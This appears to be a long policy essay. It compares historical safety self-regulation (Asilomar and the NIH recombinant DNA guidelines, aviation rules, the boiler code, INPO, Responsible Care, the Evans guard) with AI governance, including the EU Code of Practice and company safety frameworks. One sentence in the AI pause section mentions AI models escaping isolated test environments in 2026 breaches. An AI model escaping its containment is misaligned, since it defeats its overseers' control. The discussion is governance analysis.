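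The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter in July. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new combinations of drug resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The letter also urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause therefore covered specific experiments, and scientists would reconsider it by a set date. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen signed the letter, although they were leaders in the research it restricted. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist,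 called the letter pompous.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Three working groups had to recommend precautions. The group on plasmids produced a long, cautious report. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. The group on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, disagreed and wanted researchers to wait for safer methods.

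Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock by promoting biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would be less dangerous. Several specialists worked late that night on a design for a safer virus to carry foreign DNA.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling the research. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning, participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five opposed the statement as a whole. Cohen, one of them, objected to voting on it without seeing the final wording.

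The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It called for precautions that would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. It also recommended that scientists continue to defer a few experiments, including those with genes for toxins.

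### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, with only scientists as members. The committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules. Its first full proposal, in July 1975, drew many critical letters, most of them complaining that it was too lax. The committee prepared another version and in December voted item by item on which wording to keep. After a public meeting, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

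The guidelines banned any deliberate release of altered organisms and some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They assigned most other experiments a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Those using *E. coli* also had a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
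| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air must flow into the laboratory, not out of it |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, with scientists working through built-in gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with suitable plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened version; in laboratory tests, the foreign DNA may survive outside special conditions in no more than one cell in 100 million |
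| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

To weaken K-12, researchers made it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, for example, or made it sensitive to sunlight and bile.

The two kinds of containment backed each other up. Suppose a cell has one chance in 1,000 of escaping, and its foreign DNA then has one chance in 100 million of surviving. If the two failures are independent, the combined chance is one in 100 billion. A dense culture can hold about a billion cells per millilitre, so 100 millilitres would contain 100 billion cells, enough for one such combined failure on average. Volume therefore mattered, and the guidelines generally limited experiments with DNA known to make harmful products to 10 litres.

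*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) gives the levels used in this example. A biologist who wanted to study a chicken gene in 1976 would have used the scheme as follows.

1. The biologist checks the list of banned experiments. Ordinary chicken DNA is not on it.
2. The simplest method is to cut up all of the chicken's DNA and put random pieces into bacteria. One of those pieces might contain an unknown harmful gene or a hidden virus, so this experiment needs P3 and EK2.
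3. The biologist could instead purify the gene first. If it makes up at least 99% of the DNA and there is evidence that no harmful genes are present, either level can drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
4. Once the biologist has isolated bacteria carrying only the wanted piece, and has shown that it is harmless, the work can continue at P2 and EK1.

With monkey DNA, the second step would have required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed in January 1977, so the biologist would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories. With DNA from an adult frog, P2 and EK2 would have been enough. The committee treated primate DNA as the most dangerous because its genes were the most likely to work in people and it might contain viruses that infect people.

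The rule was precise enough that researchers knew what to do and inspectors could check laboratories, and the NIH could change the containment levels. But the rule was based on guesses. Nobody had shown that monkey DNA was more dangerous than frog DNA in a bacterium. The NIH admitted in its environmental statement that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

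### Why researchers complied

The guidelines had no criminal penalties, but most American researchers in the field depended on federal grants. Applicants to the NIH had to estimate the hazards of their work, propose containment levels and certify that they had suitable facilities. A committee at each university examined the equipment, and the NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgment. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) notes that other federal agencies soon agreed to apply the same rules to researchers they funded.

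Publication also helped enforce the guidelines, which recommended that papers describe the containment used so that other specialists could judge whether it was adequate. A scientist who did a banned experiment in secret could not easily claim credit for the result. The field was small, and many of its leading researchers knew one another, so colleagues would probably have noticed a sudden unexplained success.

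These pressures were weaker on private companies, which the guidelines did not bind. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to industry. More than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill would have required people not covered by the guidelines to at least tell the government what they were doing, but Congress did not act on it either.

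The NIH instead created a voluntary scheme for companies in January 1980. Talbot reported in 1983 that 51 companies had registered their safety committees. Some had also asked permission to exceed 10 litres, which was necessary to produce insulin and other medicines. This was encouraging, but the count can't be used to judge the companies that did not take part.

### Testing the feared hazards

The guidelines restricted some of the experiments that could show whether the restrictions were necessary. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they already knew about *E. coli*. They agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. By then, some of the scientists who had called for the pause had changed their minds about the risk.

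The best-known direct test used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. An NIH team that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The guidelines required some of the strictest containment for experiments with animal viruses, so the team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of biological weapons research. Opponents sued to stop the experiment in *Mack v. Califano* (1978), but it went ahead.

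The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the recombinant material did cause infections when the team injected it directly, though far less readily than the virus itself. Most biologists found this reassuring. Rosenberg and Simon argued in Nature in December 1979 that the experiments had not covered all the risks.

The historian Susan Wright has made the more serious charge that scientists designed the tests to reassure the public. Grist quotes remarks from a planning meeting, including "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". It also says that some test animals developed tumours, and wrongly claims that no major journal published the disturbing results. The journal Science published the team's work in 1979, including its tests for tumours in hamsters. Wright's evidence about motives is harder to dismiss. Rowe had also sat on the NIH's advisory committee, so the testers were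 not fully independent of those judging the rules.

Even so, polyoma was a fairly demanding test, because a small amount of the virus can infect a mouse. The test gave good evidence about K-12 but much weaker evidence about other bacteria.

The NIH relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1978 it lowered many containment levels, exempted some low-risk experiments, and added a procedure for regular revision, which it used for later changes. The polyoma results had not yet appeared, so the December revision relied more on the experts' agreement at Falmouth than on the new test. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with that strain.

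David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell wanted to go further and make the guidelines entirely voluntary. The advisory committee rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Talbot wrote the next year that researchers had produced millions of bacterial colonies with recombinant DNA and nobody had demonstrated any hazard. This record supports relaxing the rules, but it does not show that the caution of 1975 was foolish, since nobody had the record then.

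### Who was missing from Asilomar

Berg chose the final list of participants, and nearly all of them were molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group whose members included biologists, sent the conference an open letter that argued decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for a longer pause. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

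The organisers also concentrated on laboratory accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Their defence is that they had three and a half days and could barely agree on laboratory safety. A wider agenda might have produced no rules at all. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a weapons ban to the guidelines, because it thought a 1972 international convention already covered recombinant DNA. That was legally reasonable, but the Soviet Union had signed the convention and was secretly running a large weapons programme, which a ban in the NIH guidelines would not have stopped.

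Another criticism is that the scientists wanted to keep legislators away. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says that participants hoped their own restrictions would reduce the perceived need for government oversight. Fredrickson's account of the lawyers' evening partly supports this, but people can have selfish reasons for writing a good rule. The stronger objection is that people living near the laboratories would share the risk and had no vote.

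On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing about recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city council called for a six-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4 and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of the board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

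The board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Scientists explained their plans to people outside the field, and supporters and opponents debated safety measures in public. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council agreed in February. Issues in Science and Technology says residents had asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also passed laws.

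The board's approval meant more to residents than the NIH's because its members had no careers in the research and could have recommended a ban, though the board arguably spent months approving what the NIH had already decided. Local laws could also cover private laboratories that the NIH's funding rules did not. The ordinance evidently did not drive the biotechnology industry away, since Cambridge later became a centre for it, though Harvard and MIT probably deserve much of the credit.

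### Voluntary pauses in AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Vermeer compares such appeals to earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but according to Harvard International Review, development appeared to accelerate. Elon Musk signed it and started an AI company the same year.

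Berg's letter had several advantages over the 2023 letter. Many of its signatories did the research, so they could begin the pause by stopping their own work. Most people who signed the 2023 letter did not run a leading AI laboratory. Biologists could also recognise a forbidden experiment from its description, whereas applying "more powerful than GPT-4" required a judgment about systems that did not yet exist. The NIH could withhold grants from researchers who ignored the rules that followed. AI companies rely instead on investors and customers, who often reward speed, and they can keep their methods secret without losing credit for the product.

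A company can still pause by itself. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no particular incident had led to the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended). Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

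Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI research works, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and the delay does not bind its competitors.

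A pause can do more than delay work. The 1974 pause lasted about seven months, and its most valuable result was an agreement on how to resume the research. Anthropic could similarly use six weeks to fix weaknesses it would otherwise carry into the next model. But Berg's group had to persuade a room of fellow specialists, and then the NIH, that its precautions were good enough, whereas Anthropic can restart training whenever it is satisfied with its own precautions.

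AI developers also lack a good equivalent of biological containment. Their nearest counterpart to a P3 laboratory is an isolated test environment, and that isolation failed in several of the 2026 breaches. Biologists had a second barrier because they used weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. An AI model that reaches an outside system can be just as capable there as it was in the test.

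## Rules written with or by the industry

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, most of whom depended on grants, a company can gain a lot from a weak rule, because compliance costs money and competitors may not comply. Governments often let companies help draft the rules anyway, since company engineers know the equipment best. This worked reasonably well for American aviation, steam boilers and nuclear power. A similar effort in the chemical industry achieved less than its founders promised.

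### The air regulations of 1926

In the early 1920s, an American pilot needed no federal licence to carry passengers. The Coolidge Foundation describes an airline industry with inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, no airports or marked routes, and a sceptical public. Aviation leaders believed they could not build a business in these conditions, so they asked to be regulated. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926.

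The act left most of the detail to the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover. In August, Hoover chose William MacCracken to run the new Aeronautics Branch. MacCracken had helped persuade Congress to pass the act. The FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr* says the regulations came out of conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the Army, the Navy and the Post Office. MacCracken issued them on 31 December, less than five months after taking the job.

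Time's *National Affairs* summarised a 45-page code that required inspection of every new or rebuilt aircraft, set a minimum age of 16 for private pilots and 18 for others, and normally banned flying below 500 feet. The Air Commerce Act also let the Secretary of Commerce demand a new aircraft's design calculations. To reduce the work of a small staff, the Secretary could accept reports from qualified employees of the manufacturer or owner, according to the text in the Eno Center for Transportation's *1926 Air Commerce Act* (2023).

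Government inspectors enforced the code, leniently at first. The branch took no action until 22 March 1927, to give pilots time to learn the rules. Violators could be fined up to $500, but the FAA says that the usual fine was $25 and that most fines went to drunk pilots. In the 1928 fiscal year, 54% of violators received no penalty. Late that year, the branch created an enforcement section consisting of a chief, an assistant and a clerk.

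The fines were so small that the licence probably mattered more. Aircraft needed one for interstate commerce, and an official could withdraw permission on the spot. When the head of a Boston flying school said that meteorology was the science of instruments, "because aircraft instruments use a meter", the branch's lawyer immediately closed the school. Honest operators had reason to welcome such enforcement, since crashes by incompetent pilots frightened their customers.

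### The boiler code

The steamboat laws did not apply to factory boilers, and for most of the nineteenth century insurers were the main check on those. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had a direct interest in preventing explosions because it would have to pay for them. In 1888 it drew up standards for boilers, which the manufacturers' association adopted the next year, but the standards had no legal force. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

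In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and burning coals set fire to the wreckage. ASME's *Engineering History* gives 58 deaths and 117 injuries. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its requirements in 1908. Ohio drafted its own rules in 1911.

Separate state rules were a nuisance for anyone who sold boilers across the country. Brennan quotes an industry official in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* who had seen a boiler with 22 different approval stamps.

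ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single code in 1911. Meier also ran a boiler company. The committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board, and Brennan's list of its other members includes two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. ASME published their code in 1915, over the opposition of some manufacturers and railroad managers. Its basic formula for a boiler shell was

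highest working pressure = plate strength × thickness × joint efficiency ÷ (radius × 5)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a share of the strength of solid plate. For a boiler with a radius of 36 inches, made from half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with seams 85% as strong as the plate, the pressure limit is about 130 pounds per square inch. This includes a safety factor of 5, so the shell should not burst below about 650. A manufacturer could do this calculation before cutting any metal, and an inspector could repeat it.

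ASME could not enforce its code, but states could, and they began adopting it as law. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which one of its founders described as the code committee's enforcement body. Its aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 it had authorised 75 manufacturers and its stamp was on 20,000 boilers. Manufacturers complied because they could not legally sell a substandard boiler in a state that had adopted the code, and because they could now sell one approved design in many states.

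According to ASME, its boiler code was law, at least in part, in 49 states and every Canadian province by about 2001. The code had grown from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 large ones, and over 800 volunteers worked on it. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding. That is probably fair, although ASME is judging its own work, and better steel and welding also made boilers safer.

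When a private committee's text becomes law, a company with influence over the committee can also use that text against competitors. McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, began winning customers with a new design. According to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, the chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code for these devices was closely associated with McDonnell & Miller. He arranged a misleading official reply suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to put off customers. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982).

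The Department of Justice (1970) had earlier sued ASME and the National Board, alleging that their rules unreasonably restricted boiler imports. By about 2001, more than a quarter of the companies ASME had accredited were outside the United States and Canada, so foreign makers could evidently qualify by then.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies feared that one more badly run reactor could destroy the industry. A presidential commission told them to "set and police" their own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. In December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to avoid tighter control by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO's early years, Rees judges the institute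 surprisingly successful.

The companies' chief executives sit on INPO's board, so in principle the companies control the organization that inspects them. StoneTurn (2011), a review of nuclear safety regulation that draws on Rees, says the board rarely overruled the staff. The fullest description of the inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 spill.

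At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more writing and reviewing its findings. Members watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant handled its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want staff to confuse ticking boxes with safety.

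INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

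The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged highly rated plants lower premiums. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried the second option. INPO could hire good inspectors because it matched industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor.

The Peach Bottom case established INPO's authority but also showed the limits of peer pressure. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Pennsylvania plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. In 1987, more than two years after INPO first reported the problems, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their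 jobs.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. Emergency shutdowns also became less frequent. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC was also tightening its rules and every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the companies' own teams.

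Secrecy remains the main point of dispute. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when reports are private. A group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader fought for nine years to see reports held by the NRC, and lost in 1993. A 1985 review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the companies rejected. StoneTurn thinks publication would make INPO more powerful. However, INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems, and the NRC can act on them.

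### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that the public did not distinguish good companies from bad ones. In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

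The programme had ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices. Companies had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each set its own target, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the first major study, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

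King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
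2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they predicted a plant's releases from its size, measured by its number of employees: predicted releases = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × size².
3. They scored each plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction, then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They measured how much each firm's score improved from one year to the next, and compared members with non-members from 1990 onwards, allowing for differences in size, public visibility and initial pollution.

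Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, which is about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual improvement. The difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to remove fixed differences between firms that their data did not capture. This test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

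Total releases fell by nearly half across the industry. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. One possible reason is that membership helped poor performers avoid scrutiny. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong, and outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their releases more carefully. The main model explained less than 7% of the variation.

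A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, at a time when pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found that membership did reduce accidents, by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants on one method and 0.66 on another. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work best where it helps firms do something already in their interest.

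### What the successes had in common

| | Who drafted the rules | Who checked | What a firm could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air regulations, 1926 | New federal office, after conferences with the industry | Federal inspectors | Its licence |
| Boiler code, 1915 | Engineering society's committee of makers, an insurer and professors | State inspectors | The right to sell in states that adopted the code |
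| INPO, 1979 | The industry's own institute | INPO staff and employees of other companies | Standing with other executives, cheaper insurance and, through the NRC, permission to operate |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Trade association | The firm itself | Membership, in theory |

Fear for the industry's reputation does not explain the difference, because the chemical companies had that too. Nor does the identity of the drafter, since boiler makers helped write a code that worked. The successful schemes met three conditions that Responsible Care did not:

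- someone outside the firm checked what it was doing;
- that person, and not the firm, decided whether it was good enough;
- a firm that failed could lose something it needed.

King and Lenox reach a similar conclusion and suggest that "informed outsiders" may have to administer the penalties. They add that INPO had few members and that regulation protected them from much of the usual competition, which probably made it easier for electricity companies to lend one another inspectors. Such protection was not essential in every case, because boiler makers did compete.

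Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but other failures are consistent with it. From 2004 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The Commission's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The chemical association drew a similar lesson and made independent certification compulsory for Responsible Care in 2005, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes.

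### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, which the Code of Practice supplies. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. AI companies could comment on the drafts and had separate workshops with the experts. Some campaigners thought this gave the companies too much influence.

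Two of the code's three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models that pose a systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to:

- write a safety framework and follow it;
- assess at least four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control;
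- decide in advance what level of each risk is unacceptable;
- use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator;
- protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

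The code does well on consequences. Signing is voluntary, but the act applies to everyone, and a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission can penalise companies whether or not they sign. This resembles the boiler code, which nobody had to accept but which became the easiest way to satisfy a law.

The code is weaker on outside checking. The AI Office receives the companies' reports and can investigate, but its evaluation unit is small. By comparison, INPO had about 250 technical staff in 2010, for an industry whose technology changed far more slowly than AI does. The code's independent evaluators help, although the companies usually choose them and negotiate their access. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

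The code's greatest weakness is that each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Responsible Care similarly let firms choose their own targets. Davies and Smakman argue from the history of British regulation that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of safety measures, to avoid conflicts of interest. The AI Office could move in that direction by comparing the limits companies submit and challenging the loosest. Its enforcement powers are still new, so it is too early to tell whether it will.

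### The Frontier Model Forum and company frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical advice on subjects such as testing, and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is useful, and similar to how INPO circulates lessons among plants. But the companies did not give the Forum INPO's other functions, inspecting and grading members, so it meets none of the three conditions.

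It would be hard to turn the Forum into an INPO, because an inspector on loan from Google would learn OpenAI's most valuable secrets. The National Commission raised the same objection for oil companies, and warned that executives would want assurance that cooperating on safety did not break competition law. Inspectors from universities or independent evaluators could reduce the risk to companies' secrets. Insurance is also missing. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to settle whether insurers can exclude AI risks from their policies, and recommend that governments buying frontier AI require the developer to have explicit cover.

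Most leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating when a model's risks would be intolerable and what they would do in that case. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards the company must have for each before releasing a model that has it.

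At first, companies risked only their reputations if they broke these promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require outside inspections, so the attorney general may not find out about a violation unless an employee reports it.

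Competition puts pressure on these standards. Under the framework OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announces this publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This is understandable for a company acting alone, but under the boiler code a manufacturer could not use thinner plates even if a competitor did.

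## Rules that missed the danger and agencies with two jobs

A binding rule can commit a whole industry to the wrong remedy, as happened after the US Treasury adopted the Evans safety guard in 1854. Regulators have also applied rules written for one machine to a very different one, and legislatures have asked a single agency both to regulate an industry and to help it grow.

### The Evans safety guard

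Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, wanted a boiler to release its steam before it became dangerously hot, whatever the engineer was doing. In his 1850 design, a metal cup sat on a flue, one of the pipes that carried hot gases through the water. An alloy made mainly of tin and lead held a small bladed wheel in place inside the cup. If the flue grew too hot, the alloy melted and the wheel turned, which released a weight and opened a valve. The cup also shielded the alloy from steam pressure, which had spoiled the French plates that Bache tested.

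The guard was supposed to detect both excessive pressure and low water. When a boiler has plenty of water, the temperature of the steam rises with its pressure, so an alloy with the right melting point should open the valve at a chosen pressure. When the water runs low, the exposed flue overheats, and the alloy should melt at a much lower pressure. Thomas Haldeman, the steamboat captain who championed the guard, reported seeing it open at 150 pounds per square inch with enough water, and at no more than 50 with too little.

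The 1852 steamboat act required fusible alloy on the flues of high-pressure boilers "in a suitable manner". William Gouge, a Treasury official, decided that only an alloy shielded from steam pressure was suitable, and in April 1854 the supervising inspectors adopted a resolution to that effect. Evans's patented guard was the obvious way to comply, though the resolution did not name it. Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 western steamboats, about half the fleet, had one by 1856, up from 135 just before the act.

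The Treasury still needed a reliable alloy, but Evans would not reveal his recipe. In early 1854 the Treasury asked James Booth, a chemist at the US Mint, to develop one. Booth found that many mixtures of tin and lead have no single melting point and turn mushy before they become liquid. In some, the mushy stage spanned 65 degrees Fahrenheit, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 pounds per square inch in steam pressure. Booth called such an alloy "absolutely valueless". By February 1855 he had a table of melting points for pressures up to 110 pounds, but inspectors in St. Louis needed alloys for 150 and 160.

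Most engineers disliked the guard. An association in Wheeling called the alloy "a perfect failure". The St. Louis association, which had 280 members, argued more carefully that scientists disagreed about melting points, small impurities changed them, and repeated melting gave inconsistent results. Engineers also had selfish reasons, since they feared Evans's monopoly and thought an automatic device would lower their wages. Some fastened the guards down. In one year a New Orleans inspector revoked twelve engineers' licences, mostly for tampering with guards, safety valves or similar devices.

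James McCord, an inspector in St. Louis, collected records from about 80 boats and found that the alloy melted at pressures 10 to 30 pounds away from the expected level. Gouge replied that the guard measured heat, so the pressure at which the alloy melted should vary. That was a fair answer for boilers with low water, but tests on the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856 showed that the high-pressure alloys melted at least 10 degrees above the intended temperature. Bernhardt also suspects that owners fitted low-pressure alloys to high-pressure boilers, which would explain the frequent false alarms.

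The steamboat *Princess* had a guard on every boiler when it exploded in February 1859, killing scores of people. Haldeman suspected that the engineers had tied the guards down, but the wreck was too badly damaged to tell. That December, Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb reminded the supervising inspectors that they could not repeal an act of Congress. But local inspectors had largely stopped ordering the alloy, and the guard went out of use in the early 1860s.

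The 1871 steamboat law allowed plugs of pure tin instead. Tin melts sharply at about 450 degrees Fahrenheit, well above the temperature of steam at 150 pounds. A tin plug therefore could not warn of a moderate excess of pressure, but it could melt when low water left the flue bare.

The guard was a reasonable idea because it addressed a real cause of explosions. The Treasury's mistake was to press it on hundreds of boats before anyone could make a dependable alloy. Because Congress had written fusible alloy into the statute, inspectors could not lawfully drop it when there was evidence against it. The guard also cannot explain the sharp fall in explosions in 1853, since the Treasury only began promoting it in 1854.

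### The Locomotive Acts

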